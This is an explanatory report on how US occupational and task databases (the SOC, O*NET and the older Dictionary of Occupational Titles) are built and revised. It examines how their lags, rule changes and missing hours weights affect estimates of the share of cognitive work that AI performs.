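# Occupational and task databases as a measure of how far AI automation has spread

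## Occupation lists, task lists and the share of work done by AI

An occupational classification is an official list of the kinds of work that people do for pay. Employers make up their own job titles, so governments need a shared list to ensure that, for example, a wage survey and a census count the same people as nurses. A task database starts from such a list and adds short descriptions of what people in each occupation do. For decades, labor statisticians and career advisers were the main users of both. Economists, AI companies and forecasters now also use them to estimate how much human work AI could do or already does. The estimates that attract the most interest are for cognitive work, such as reading, writing, calculating, deciding and talking.

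### The occupation list

The American list is the Standard Occupational Classification, or SOC. The White House Office of Management and Budget issues it and requires every federal agency that publishes figures on occupations to use it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revising the Standard Occupational Classification* describes four levels, with 23 major groups divided into 98 minor groups, 459 broad occupations and 867 detailed occupations. Each detailed occupation has a six-digit code that shows its place in these levels. The code for animal scientists, 19-1011, puts them in major group 19 (life, physical and social sciences), minor group 19-1000 (life scientists) and broad occupation 19-1010 (agricultural and food scientists).

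A job is the set of activities that one person performs, and an occupation is a group of jobs that share certain defining tasks. A hospital may employ a "Coronary Care Unit Staff Nurse", but the SOC classifies that person as a registered nurse, along with many nurses who never see a coronary patient. When somebody does the work of two occupations, the coder generally picks the one that demands more skill, so a sales manager who also sells things is counted only as a sales manager, and the statistics don't record the selling.

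Other countries have similar lists. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, maintains the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO) so that governments can compare their figures. The European Commission's ESCO builds on ISCO and adds a catalogue of skills for each occupation.

### One occupation in O*NET

The SOC gives each occupation a code, a title and a short definition, which is too little to work out what AI might do in it. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database, describes 923 occupations in more detail. Its smallest unit is the task statement, a sentence describing one piece of work in one occupation, and it contains about 18,800 of these.

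Proofreading is a good example because most people can picture AI doing at least some of it. O*NET OnLine lists *Proofreaders and Copy Markers* under the code 43-9081.00. The part before the point is the SOC code, in which 43 stands for office and administrative support. The last two digits are specific to O*NET and let the Department of Labor split an SOC occupation where it wants more detail. For instance, 11-9041.01 separates biofuels development managers from other engineering managers.

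The occupation has thirteen task statements. Marking errors in copy ranks first, with an importance score of 93 out of 100, and reading corrected proofs to make sure nothing was missed scores 90. Consulting authors about changes scores 74, and writing headlines and captions scores 66. Nine tasks are "core", two are "supplemental", and two are new and have no scores yet.

Typesetting and measuring the elements of a page is listed as a supplemental task, even though it scores 82, higher than three of the core tasks. O*NET's *Task Statements* defines a core task as one with an average importance of at least 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 and a relevance of at least 67%, where relevance is the share of people in the occupation who say the task is part of their job. A score of 82 on the website's scale is far above 3 out of 5, so typesetting must have fallen short on relevance, and more than a third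 of the proofreaders surveyed evidently don't do it. Those who do presumably think it is very important. The entry therefore describes a composite proofreader, and many real proofreaders do only some of the listed tasks.

The third rating is frequency. Respondents choose among seven categories, from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more", and the database stores the percentage who chose each. The National Center for O*NET Development's *O*NET Data Dictionary* (2026) gives an example in which 83% of shuttle drivers and chauffeurs perform a task daily, 7% perform it hourly or more, and most of the rest perform it a few times a week or a month. Only 61 people answered, so the 95% confidence interval around the 83% runs from 50% to 96%. A daily task may take five minutes or most of the afternoon, but none of the three ratings records the hours spent.

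Most of these ratings come from people who do the work. O*NET's contractor samples businesses from a commercial register of roughly 18 million, favoring those likely to employ people in the occupation, and someone at each business gives questionnaires to randomly chosen employees. Each employee answers one of three general questionnaires and completes a checklist of tasks for the occupation. Where such workers are scarce or hard to reach, the program instead surveys "occupation experts", who are supervisors, trainers and experienced workers found through professional associations. In its application to renew the survey, O*NET (2024) reported that experts had covered about a quarter of occupations and that this could rise to 40% by early 2027, because fewer employers and employees were responding. *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025)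 puts the average at 71 observations per occupation. Trained analysts rate skills and abilities, which are more abstract. One group of ratings, on personal traits such as intellectual curiosity, already comes partly from AI, and the data dictionary lists its source as "AI/Expert".

Each task statement belongs to exactly one occupation, so similar work in different occupations is hard to spot, as when a proofreader checks figures against an original and an auditor does much the same. O*NET connects such tasks through work activities, which have three levels: 2,087 detailed activities, 332 intermediate ones and 41 general ones. Every task links to one or more detailed activities, and every detailed activity belongs to one intermediate activity and so to one general one. O*NET OnLine lists eight detailed activities for proofreaders, including proofreading documents for accuracy, filing records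 and "Report news to the public", which is probably there because of the headline-writing task. O*NET also scores every occupation on the same 41 general activities. Proofreaders score 84 for getting information and 0 for operating vehicles.

In the survey's one question about automation, workers rate how automated their job is. Among proofreaders, 35% answered "slightly" and 13% "not at all". These answers reflect workers' impressions of their whole job and do not distinguish a spell-checker from a language model.

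These databases were created mostly for purposes unrelated to AI. Federal law requires the Department of Labor to maintain a national system of labor market information that includes trends in skills, and the department does this mainly through O*NET, which replaced the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. O*NET is intended for people choosing careers, job centers, training boards and employers, for whom a list of an occupation's characteristic tasks is enough. Someone deciding between proofreading and court reporting doesn't need the tasks to add up to forty hours a week, but measuring AI's share of the work requires something like that.

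### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists turned to task lists when they changed how they thought about machines. The older approach treats the whole economy as one formula that turns capital and labor into output. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) traces it to Robert Solow's growth theory of the 1950s. In its classic form, $Y = AK^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$, labor always receives the fraction $1-\alpha$ of income, however large the technology term $A$ becomes. This fits poorly with the fall in labor's share across rich countries from the 1980s on. Later versions let machines replace workers more or less easily, but they still don't show which of a proofreader's tasks a machine might take over.

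In their 2003 paper *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane treated a job as a bundle of tasks and argued that computers take over the routine ones, which a programmer can write down as explicit rules. A computer can add up a ledger, for example, but a person still has to persuade the client, and that work becomes more valuable as the arithmetic gets cheaper. Using the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* to measure tasks, they found that routine work shrank most in the industries that took up computers fastest. Language models have since weakened the link between automation and explicit rules, because nobody can write down the rules by which a model drafts a letter, but researchers still treat jobs as bundles of tasks.

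Scoring O*NET tasks has also become a standard method for estimating how many workers a shock could affect. A researcher scores each task, or bundle of tasks, for its vulnerability to the shock, combines the scores into one for each occupation, and multiplies that by the number of people in the occupation, which comes from surveys that use SOC codes. Meisenbacher and colleagues list offshoring (2009), working from home (2020) and large language models (2024) as shocks that economists have studied this way. The method works because O*NET and the surveys share these codes, which link, for example, the thirteen tasks of a proofreader to the 12,000 proofreaders employed in 2024.

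### Four different claims

"AI is taking over proofreading" could mean any of four things, and published figures slide between them easily.

The statement that AI does proofreading could mean that AI is able to find the errors on a page about as well as a person would. Exposure scores, which rate how far AI could do or speed up the tasks of an occupation, measure this kind of ability. It could also mean that people use AI for proofreading, for example by pasting pages into a chatbot and then reading the result themselves. Usage data, which record what people ask AI systems to do, capture this. It could mean that AI does the proofreading without a person, so that the corrected text goes to the printer without anyone reading it first. Economists call this automation, and they call it augmentation when a person still does the work with AI's help. Or it could mean that a publisher now employs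 one fewer proofreader.

AI capability, use, automation and job loss don't always go together. A model may be good enough to proofread contracts years before a law firm trusts it with one. Exposure scores don't measure this delay, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticize them for measuring technical feasibility while leaving out the economic, legal and social factors that determine how fast people adopt the technology. Heavy use may not mean automation if users check every page. Automation may not reduce employment either, because it can lower a product's price and lead customers to buy enough more of it to keep everyone busy. New tasks can also appear.

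The evidence that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had gathered on that last step by September 2025 was mixed. In the United States, firms that adopted AI had cut their hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13%, while in Denmark the effects were smaller than 1%. Demand fell most, by 20% to 50%, for skills such as writing and translation on online freelance platforms. This may be because a freelance contract is often for a single task, so when AI does that task, the freelancer has no other work left in the contract.

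### The automation share

The automation share is the percentage of a defined body of work that AI performs, and it concerns automation in the strict sense, work that AI does without a person. For cognitive work the formula is

$$A = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, c_i\, a_i}{\sum_i w_i\, c_i}$$

where the sum runs over all the tasks on the list. The task weight $w_i$ is how much task $i$ counts, by hours, wages or some other measure. The marker $c_i$ is 1 if the task counts as cognitive and 0 if it doesn't. And $a_i$ is the fraction of the task that AI does, from 0 to 1. The denominator is all the cognitive work there is, and the numerator is the part of it that AI does.

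A hypothetical insurance clerk has three tasks that together would take 40 hours a week without AI.

| Task | Hours ($w$) | Cognitive? ($c$) | AI could do | People use AI on | AI does alone ($a$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing letters to customers | 20 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Checking claims against policies | 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Fetching and shelving paper files | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

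The automation share is (20 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.3) / (20 + 10), or 15/30, which is 50%. Filing is left out of both the numerator and the denominator because it is not cognitive work; including it would lower the share to 15/40, or 37.5%. Replacing $a$ with the other two columns gives 93% for the share of the clerk's cognitive work that AI could do and 80% for the share that people use AI on. The clerk still has a job, so a count of jobs lost would be zero. All of these numbers are correct, and a careless headline writer could call any of them the "share of work done by AI".

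It matters that the weights are hours without AI. Suppose a statistician measured the clerk's week after AI had arrived and found 8 hours of letters and 7 of checking. With those hours as the weights and the same values of $a$, the share would be 6.9/15, or 46%, although the work itself has not changed. A task that AI had taken over completely would have no hours left and would drop out of the calculation. Weighting tasks by people's current working hours can therefore understate automation most where it has gone furthest.

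### What the figure takes for granted

An automation share for a whole economy is easy to calculate, but it depends on five assumptions about its inputs.

The list of tasks has to be current, because work missing from it has a weight of zero, whether people or AI do it. Two tasks newly listed for proofreaders, designing page layouts and checking facts on the internet, still await ratings. The latest release of the database, O*NET 31.0, updated task ratings for 205 occupations, leaving most with older ones. If AI creates work for people, such as checking what AI has written, the list will be late to include that too, and the measured share of work done by AI will be too high.

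The tasks have to be separable. One of the proofreader's core tasks is to "Archive documents, conduct research, and read copy", and it's not obvious what value of $a$ to give it if AI does the research and a person does the rest. Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) make this complaint about O*NET's compound tasks in general in *Where can AI be used?*. Tasks that are listed separately can also depend on each other. A proofreader can discuss changes with an author because she has just read the manuscript, and if AI does the reading, she may have to read it herself before that discussion.

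Then $a$ has to be measurable for thousands of tasks. Researchers can rate the tasks, match records of AI use to them, or test AI on samples of them. Ratings and tests mostly show what AI could do, and records of use show what people ask it to do. Estimating what AI does alone from either takes a further step, which in the invented clerk's case lowers the figure from 93% or 80% to 50%.

Both the task weights and the boundary of cognitive work have to be defensible. O*NET doesn't record the hours spent on each task, and its importance scores measure something else. The boundary is hard to draw for tasks like checking a page layout, which proofreaders do with a "printer's ruler or layout software" in O*NET's wording, because the formula requires each task to be coded as either 0 or 1.

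Finally, the total has to be relevant to whatever people want to forecast with it. Often that is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Whether a rising share indicates progress toward it depends on how much the remaining tasks hold back the rest. If no claim can go out until the clerk has fetched the paper file, AI could write every letter and check every claim, the automation share would reach 100%, and customers might still get their money hardly any sooner.

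## How often the lists are revised

An automation share leaves out work that isn't on the list, so it matters how long new work takes to be added. In the United States, this depends on two revision schedules. The government revises its occupation list, the SOC, about once a decade. O*NET publishes a new release several times a year, but each release updates only some of the information, and usually only a minority of the task ratings.

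### The SOC's ten-year cycle

The government first issued the SOC in 1977 and revised it for 1980, 2000, 2010 and 2018. The early editions were little used outside the census. Starting with the 2000 edition, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required all the main federal statistics on occupations to follow the SOC. Each edition is named for the year in which agencies start collecting data with it, and work on it begins years earlier. OMB (2006) invited comments on the 2010 edition in May 2006, and the 2018 edition took more than five years to prepare.

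A standing committee of officials from 18 federal agencies and offices does most of the work of revising the list. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) chairs it, and its members include the Census Bureau and the Internal Revenue Service. The committee began work on the 2028 edition in December 2023. The first public step was OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 10 Standard Occupational Classification (SOC)* (2024), a notice of June 12, 2024 that gave people two months to send in proposals. The committee reads the proposals, does its own research and drafts recommendations, which OMB publishes in a second notice for public comment. The committee then sends its final recommendations to the Chief Statistician at OMB. OMB decides on the new list and announces it in a third notice, and the agencies start using it in 2028.

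The second notice had apparently not come out by early December 2026, and the timetable in BLS's *2028 SOC Revision* lists its date only as "TBD". The committee planned to send OMB its draft by the end of 2025, but in September of that year it was still reviewing the first round of comments, according to BLS's *Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) System Update* (2025). BLS expected to publish the final list in spring 2027, which now looks optimistic because the second round of comments will presumably also take a couple of months, and the committee then has to review them.

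Anyone can propose a new occupation, but they have to show that the work differs enough from work already on the list, and either BLS or the Census Bureau has to be able to find the people who do it. There is no minimum size. Surveys can pick up a small occupation if its members cluster in a few industries, and may miss a larger one whose members are spread across the economy. Freelancers are even harder to find, because employer surveys don't reach them and household surveys collect only a very brief description of each person's work. People whose job is checking what AI systems have written could easily go undetected for years while their numbers grow.

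People whose work fits no listed occupation would still appear in the employment figures, because coders put them in a residual category such as "Computer Occupations, All Other". They would be missing from the task data, because O*NET collects data on only 923 of its 1,016 titles, and most of the other 93 are residual categories.

The SOC list has grown slowly, from 662 detailed occupations in 1977 to 867 in the 2018 edition, or about five a year. The 2018 revision added a net 27, with the largest changes in computing and healthcare. OMB plans to review the list every ten years after 2028, so an occupation that emerges in 2029 will get its own SOC code in 2038 at the earliest. O*NET may then need more time to adopt the new code. It adopted the 2018 edition in release 25.1, which came out after August 2020. But O*NET can split an SOC occupation without waiting for OMB, and release 25.1 included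 four new occupations in cybersecurity.

### How long a full pass through O*NET takes

In recent years O*NET has published new task ratings from its survey every August. The counts below come from O*NET's *Content Updates Since Release 4.0* and, for the latest release, *What's New?* (2026). The last column is 923 divided by the number of occupations.

| Release | Published | Occupations with new task ratings | Years for all 923 at that pace |
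|---|---|---|---|
| 25.0 | August 2020 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 26.0 | August 2021 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 27.0 | August 2022 | 80 | 11.5 |
| 28.0 | August 2023 | 90 | 10.3 |
| 29.0 | August 2024 | 80 | 11.5 |
| 30.0 | August 2025 | 78 | 11.8 |
| 31.0 | August 2026 | 205 | 4.5 |

If O*NET surveyed occupations in strict rotation, the average age of a rating would be half the time a full pass takes. That would be about six years at the 2025 pace and a little over two at the 2026 pace, plus the time between collecting the answers and publishing them.

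The seven releases cover 733 occupations in total. Even if no occupation came up twice, 190 of the 923 have task ratings from before August 2020 or none at all. Only four of the releases, covering 453 occupations, came out after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so for at least half of all occupations the newest task ratings, if any, are older than ChatGPT. Meisenbacher and colleagues found occupations in release 29.1 whose latest data were from 2006.

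It isn't clear whether the 2026 pace will last. O*NET has worked this fast before, when it was first filling the database. *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* lists 226 updated occupations for 2004 and about 200 each for 2005 and 2006. The program then updated between 100 and 126 a year until 2021. From 2003 to August 2025 it made 2,639 updates, or about three for each of the 895 occupations it had reached, though 119 of those had been updated only once.

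Earlier O*NET releases usually updated tasks, work activities and skills for the same number of occupations, but release 31.0 updated task ratings for 205 occupations, work activities for 177, and skills and abilities for 157. An occupation may now have tasks from 2026 and skills from ten years earlier, so researchers who combine these fields should check the date of each.

### What O*NET counts as an update

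O*NET reports that it updated all 923 occupations in 2025, as it had in each of the previous three years, and that it updated an average of 848 a year from 2016 to 2025. But in 2025 it published new task ratings for only 78 occupations, or 8%.

Both numbers are right, because O*NET counts an occupation as updated if any part of its entry has changed. For example, release 30.1, from December 2025, "updated" all 923 occupations. O*NET revised the list of related occupations for each one, using machine learning and a review by analysts. It added the AI-assisted ratings of personal traits, which it calls work styles, for 891 occupations, and used job advertisements to add new labels for software that employers often ask for. It added job titles for 14 occupations and revised the task list of one.

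Release 30.2, two months later, covered 886 occupations and updated vocational interests, job titles and "job zones", which are O*NET's levels of how much preparation an occupation needs, but it contained no new task ratings. O*NET promises only that "Portions of every profile are refreshed annually". These partial updates are useful to a career adviser who wants current job titles and software. But most of the task weights in an automation share are more than a year old, even if O*NET updated every occupation last year.

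### How a new task gets onto the list

O*NET relies on the workers and experts it surveys to write in new tasks that are missing from the checklist for their occupation. Reviewers decide whether a suggestion deserves its own task statement. If it does, O*NET publishes the statement as an "emerging task", without ratings, and adds it to the checklist for the next survey of that occupation, where respondents rate it along with the others. The two unrated tasks of proofreaders, on page layouts and fact-checking, are still at the emerging stage.

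*Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O\*NET System* (Klein, Pontikes and colleagues, 2025) describes a revised process in which language-processing software does some of the reviewing so that the program can handle more suggestions. Release 30.0 had new or changed emerging tasks for 30 occupations, and release 31.0 had them for 49.

Faster reviewing doesn't shorten the wait between surveys, though. In the worst case, people start doing a task just after O*NET has surveyed their occupation. Respondents can't write it in until the next survey, and it gets ratings only in the one after that. If O*NET surveys occupations in strict rotation, this takes two full passes, which is nine years at the 2026 pace and almost 24 at the 2025 pace. Until then, researchers who weight tasks by their ratings to calculate an automation share have to leave the task out or guess its weight.

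O*NET tried a quicker method for drones. Release 29.3 included emerging tasks involving drones for 55 occupations at once, which O*NET had identified with the help of ChatGPT and subject experts. This seems a sensible way to deal with a technology that enters many occupations at about the same time, and O*NET could presumably do the same for work with AI. A language model can suggest which occupations might use drones, but finding out how many people in them do still takes a survey. It would also be slightly circular to use a language model to write the tasks and then use those tasks to measure what language models do.

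So far, AI has replaced survey answers mostly in the parts of O*NET that describe workers more than their work. Since December 2025, O*NET has combined AI or machine learning with expert judgment to rate work styles, vocational interests and, for the first time, 41 more specific interests. The task ratings in release 31.0 still came from workers and experts. In September 2026, O*NET published a plan to expand its list of working conditions from 57 items to 81, adding items on remote work, electronic performance monitoring and screen time. It intends the new items to support AI-assisted data collection later.

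### When the rules change

Until 2024, O*NET kept a task on an occupation's list if at least 10% of the people surveyed said it was part of their job. With release 29.0, it raised the cut-off to 25%. The new rule applied to the 80 occupations with fresh ratings in that release, but also affected 466 task statements in 228 other occupations, which O*NET had not surveyed again.

Several hundred tasks disappeared between the 2023 and 2024 lists, at a time when language models were spreading quickly, so someone comparing the lists might well mistake the change for automation. The change could also affect an automation share directly. Suppose an occupation has ten tasks of equal weight and AI does four of them, giving a share of 40%. If two of the tasks that AI doesn't do fall below the new cut-off, the share becomes four out of eight, or 50%, although nobody works any differently. Two is a realistic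 number, since 466 tasks in 228 occupations is about two each.

The stricter cut-off is reasonable in itself. A task that only 15% of people in an occupation do isn't typical of that occupation, and a student choosing a career doesn't need to know about it. The change is a problem only for someone comparing one year with another.

Other changes also make ratings harder to compare over time. In the fall of 2024, O*NET introduced new descriptions of the points on the scales respondents use to rate the level of knowledge and work activities, so ratings from before and after don't mean quite the same thing. When O*NET moved to the 2018 SOC, it filled in 53 occupations by combining data from the older occupations they came from, and marked the results as transitional. The survey also relies more on experts and less on ordinary workers than it used to, so two ratings of the same task ten years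 apart may come from different kinds of people. A proofreader and a supervisor, for example, may well describe the proofreader's day differently.

For reasons like these, Meisenbacher and colleagues repeat the economist David Autor's 2013 warning that O*NET is not designed for following occupations over time. They also cite epidemiologists who in 2010 advised against using it to estimate workers' exposure to health risks, partly because its samples were small and it was rarely updated.

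The National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010), the most thorough outside review of the period, describes early surveys that help explain why updates are slow. For the first field test, the developers took 7 to 30 tasks for each of 80 groups of jobs from the old *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* and asked workers to rate them and write in others. They sent 15,529 questionnaires to contacts at 661 workplaces. Most contacts never handed them out, and only 2,489 (16%) came back. The Department of Labor then had the questionnaires simplified, but the survey still needs both the employer and the worker to cooperate.

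The reviewers also described problems with the questions. In early testing the questionnaire gave no period, so it was unclear whether people were rating their job as it was, as it had been or as it would be. Later versions asked about "your current job". The reviewers still objected that some questions asked what level of an ability people needed to "perform" the job without saying whether that meant adequately or very well. If people read such a question differently, ratings can differ between two surveys of about 70 people each even when the work hasn't changed.

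### Why statisticians prefer slow revision

China adds occupations to its official list far more often than the United States adds them to the SOC. According to Xinhua's *China recognizes 11 new occupations as new industries create fresh roles* (2026), the government recognized 11 occupations in September 2026, including AI agent developers, and 23 specialties within existing ones. This was the eighth batch since 2019. The eight batches contain 121 occupations, while the SOC has gained none in that time.

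However, the Chinese list has a different purpose. After recognizing an occupation, the labor ministry sets national standards for training and skills assessment, so early recognition can be useful even if nobody can yet count the occupation's members. A newly listed occupation may not be new to the economy. The latest batch, for example, also includes incense-making artisans. A title like "AI agent developer" is of little use for calculating an automation share without data on the tasks these people do, the hours they spend on them and how many of them there are.

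The American list is mainly for counting workers, and counts can be compared over time only if the categories stay the same. If the definition of a proofreader changed every year, nobody could say whether the number of proofreaders was rising or falling. OMB made continuity an explicit principle of the 2018 edition, and in its notice for 2028 it proposed to keep all 23 major groups because of "a strong user preference for time series continuity". OMB chose 2028 for the revision because the official list of industries changes in 2027, and agencies that use both lists can then switch to the new versions together.

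The same argument applies to an automation share. In the previous section's hypothetical example, AI did 15 of an insurance clerk's 30 hours of cognitive work, or 50%. Suppose the clerk also spent five hours a week answering customers by video, which AI didn't do and which wasn't on the list. The true share was then 15/35, or 43%. A year later, AI does 80% of the letter-writing, up from 60%, and the official list gains the video calls. The new figure is 19/35, or 54%.

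The published figures would rise from 50% to 54%, although the real rise was 11 points. If the statisticians had kept the old list, they would have published 50% and then 63%. Both figures are too high, but the 13-point rise is close to the real one. An outdated list can therefore be better than a new one for measuring how fast automation is advancing, even though a new list is better for measuring how far it has spread.

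Statisticians can get most of both by calculating the year of the switch twice, once with each list. This is easier if the old and new categories correspond, and OMB wants any occupation added for 2028 to be easy to match with the 2018 codes through a crosswalk, a table that matches one set of codes to another. O*NET keeps old releases available, so researchers can do something similar with tasks if they also correct for changes like the one in the relevance cut-off.

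In a notice of June 9 (Federal Register, 2026), the Department of Labor asked the public for ideas on modernizing O*NET and the department's career website. It named timeliness, level of detail and compatibility with other systems as things to improve. The department collected comments until August 10 and said it might use them in planning, but it has not committed to anything.

Career counselors use the database every day, and their association, NCDA (2026), agreed that the labor market is changing faster than public data can follow. It supported adding information from job advertisements and AI tools, but did not want the department to present this as equal to survey data unless it meets clear standards. It also asked the department to label every piece of data with its source, date, method and confidence level, and to keep national profiles as "the stable baseline". If O*NET labeled each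 task statement this way, a researcher could separate new work from new methods, which is very hard to do now.

Job advertisements are the most developed alternative. Meisenbacher and colleagues used language-processing software to find O*NET tasks, skills and other details in more than 155 million of them, and produced monthly figures by occupation, state and industry for 2015 to 2025. That is far quicker than any survey. But employers write advertisements to attract applicants, and may leave out much of the actual work. In an advertisement for a barista, the software correctly found the task of preparing hot and cold drinks, but also wrongly found "Determine packaging requirements". Because it matches advertisements to tasks already in O*NET, it can show that a listed task is becoming more or less common, but it can't find one that is missing from the list.

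## How classifications followed earlier technologies

The revision schedules show how late a new task could be added to the lists. The actual delay can be seen with computers and the internet, because both changed office work a great deal when the government was already describing jobs in detail.

### The Dictionary of Occupational Titles

Before O*NET, the Department of Labor described jobs in the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, or DOT. The first edition came out in 1939 to help public employment offices match people to vacancies. New editions followed in 1949, 1965 and 1977, and the last version, a revision of the 1977 edition, came out in 1991. Personal computers arrived in American offices between 1977 and 1991.

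The DOT was far more detailed than O*NET is now. Its 1977 edition had 12,099 definitions, which government analysts wrote mostly from notes they made while watching people work. The Labor Department said the definitions were based on more than 75,000 job analyses. *Work, Jobs, and Occupations*, a critical review published by the National Academies in 1980, notes that the consulting firm Booz, Allen & Hamilton counted only 53,000.

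Even so, much of the material in the 1977 edition was old. *Procedures Used to Produce the Fourth Edition Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, Cain's chapter in that review, describes how analysts visiting a company listed its jobs and compared each one with the definitions in the 1965 edition. They did a full analysis of any job that matched no definition and usually a shorter one of the rest. They were told to skip matching jobs that weren't specific to the industry, such as clerical jobs in factories. So they had little reason to look again at typists and bookkeepers, whose work computers were about to change.

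When a job matched an old definition, the analyst only had to note the differences. Cain, in *An Assessment of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, suspected that this tempted analysts to force new jobs into old definitions. She also used a sample of 307 definitions that the consultants had checked, and for 11% of them the only evidence was the 1965 definition, which came from analyses done before 1965. In total, 64% had either no new evidence or an analysis of just one or two jobs. Standards also slipped as the deadline approached. Between 1974 and 1976, 30% of the analyses were photocopies of earlier ones, up from 6% in the preceding years.

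The DOT also described factories much better than offices. Manufacturing had 8% of the country's workplaces and 32% of the employees, but 67% of the workplaces for which Cain had records. Processing, machine and bench work employed 12% of workers and had about 60% of the definitions. Clerical and sales jobs employed 25% and had 8% of the definitions. Cain pointed out that this would be reasonable if factory jobs varied more than other jobs, but nobody had any evidence on whether they did.

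More than 40 analysts at five centers spent a decade revising the Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* for its 1991 edition. In the late 1970s, the program had employed about 130 analysts at eleven centers. Before the new edition came out, the department published supplements in 1982 and 1986. It also gave temporary codes to occupations that users reported missing, and some of those codes became permanent. The 1991 edition put computing occupations in their own division, with groups for programming, networks, user support and technical support. Each definition carried the date of its latest evidence, and "1977" meant that nobody had studied the occupation since the 1977 edition.

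O*NET replaced the DOT in 1998, but its first data were derived from the DOT. According to the National Research Council, the Department of Labor took about ten years to replace these data with information from workers and analysts. During those years, email and the web became ordinary parts of office work, but an O*NET profile could still be based on a DOT entry from 1991 or even 1977.

### Measuring change between two editions

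The gap between the DOT's last two editions let economists compare descriptions of the same occupation before and after computers arrived. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) used these comparisons to measure how much work had changed within occupations.

Secretaries kept the same title while their work changed. In 1976 the government's career handbook reported that most secretaries "type, take shorthand, and deal with callers". By 2000 it described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet.

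To measure such changes, the economists picked five DOT ratings to represent five kinds of task. For example, the math an occupation required stood for analytic work, and finger dexterity stood for routine manual work. They attached the 1977 ratings to workers in census and employment surveys from 1960 to 1998. Because the ratings were fixed, the averages could change only if people moved between occupations. They then compared the 1977 and 1991 ratings of each occupation to see what had changed within it. Routine cognitive work had fallen most, and analytic and interactive work had risen most, in the occupations where computer use had grown most.

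They estimate that the task changes linked to computers raised the share of employment held by college-educated workers by 3.7 percentage points per decade from 1980 to 1998. With the ratings fixed at their 1977 level, the figure was 2.2 points, so a list frozen in 1977 would have missed about 40% of the effect. However, that 40% comes from a statistical model of what computers did. The changes within occupations that the government's examiners recorded had no net effect on demand for college graduates, because changes in routine cognitive work and in analytic work offset each other.

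Stale entries can lower this estimate. Examiners had re-evaluated occupations covering 73% of employment in Autor and colleagues' data, and the economists assumed that work in the other 27% hadn't changed. If a rating rose by 4 points in the re-evaluated occupations and by 2 in the others, the measured average increase would be 2.9 points instead of the true 3.5. Autor and colleagues therefore describe their estimate of change within occupations as a lower bound, provided that the changes in the unrevised occupations don't cancel out.

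The estimated effect of computers is less clearly a lower bound. The examiners chose occupations partly because they expected the work to have changed, and computers were an obvious reason to expect that. If they mostly passed over occupations with few computers, the data would show no change in those occupations even if the work had changed. That could make computers look more closely tied to changes in work than they were.

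The ratings were also noisy. For the 1980 review, experienced analysts at seven field centers rated the same 24 job descriptions. Their average reliability was between 0.63 and 0.70, depending on the method, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability was lower for service jobs than for factory jobs on almost every scale. A different rating in 1991 could therefore mean that a different person had rated the job. This noise matters less in an average over hundreds of occupations than in the rating of a single one. German data for 1979 to 1999, which described tasks in more detail than the DOT, showed a similar pattern, so the general result probably doesn't depend on the DOT's weaknesses.

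### When new occupations got their own codes

New occupations are easier to date than new tasks. The table gives three that came with computers and the internet.

| Occupation | When the work became common | First SOC edition with its own code | Where statisticians counted it before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web developer | Late 1990s | 2010 | Mainly network systems and data communications analysts |
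| Information security analyst | 1990s | 2010 | Mainly network systems and data communications analysts |
| Data scientist | About 2008 to 2012 | 2018 | A catch-all category |

The web opened to the public in 1991, and by the late 1990s companies were hiring large numbers of people to build sites. The 2000 edition of the SOC, nearly finished by then, had no code for these workers, and they did not get one until the 2010 edition. In its wage survey for 2010 and 2011, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) still gave one combined figure for web developers, security analysts and network architects. It began publishing separate figures for web developers in 2012, roughly fifteen years after the work became common.

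Data scientists waited slightly less time for their own code. DJ Patil and Jeff Hammerbacher popularized the job title around 2008, when they were building data teams at LinkedIn and Facebook, and the occupation got its code in the 2018 edition. According to Legis1, a site that covers legislation, statisticians had previously put these workers in a catch-all category, and the wage survey's rolling three-year collection cycle delays the figures further. The first separate wage figures for data scientists were for May 2021.

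The 1991 DOT already had an entry for a "computer security specialist", 19 years before the SOC had a code for security analysts. With more than 12,000 entries, the DOT had room for an occupation that few people yet worked in. O*NET had 1,102 occupations in 2010 and collects data on 923 now. Combining the DOT's detail with O*NET's pace of revision would be hard, since every extra occupation needs its own survey.

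An automation share calculated for 2005 would have counted web developers as network analysts, so it would have included the right number of people but been wrong about much of their work.

Some kinds of work never get their own category. The Federation of American Scientists' *Revitalizing Federal Jobs Data* reports that federal budget cuts ended work on categories for "green jobs" in 2013. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has to identify these jobs from industry and occupation codes that range from restaurants to construction.

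### Ways around the lag

Economists have found several records of work that change faster than the official occupation lists. One is the Census Bureau's index of job titles, which clerks use to convert written census responses into occupation codes. The index contains tens of thousands of titles, and each edition adds more without necessarily adding an occupation.

In *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (2011), Jeffrey Lin compared successive editions of occupational classifications to find new job titles, then looked at where the people who held them lived. New work was more common in cities that already had many college graduates and varied industries. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later used his data to show how much a single occupation had changed. In 2000, about 70% of the roughly one million computer software developers had new job titles.

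David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller extended the same approach back to 1940 in *New Frontiers* (2024). They estimated that about 60% of workers in 2018 had job titles that didn't exist in 1940. "Artificial intelligence specialist" entered the index in 2000 and "wind turbine technician" in 2010. If new titles had spread at a steady rate, about 11% of workers would have moved into new ones every ten years, roughly the interval between editions of the SOC.

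That 11% is only a rough guide to how much work is missing from a ten-year-old list. Most people with new titles still fit an existing occupation, and a new title may be a new name for old work. Work can also change under the same title. An artificial intelligence specialist in 2026 does very different things from one in 2000.

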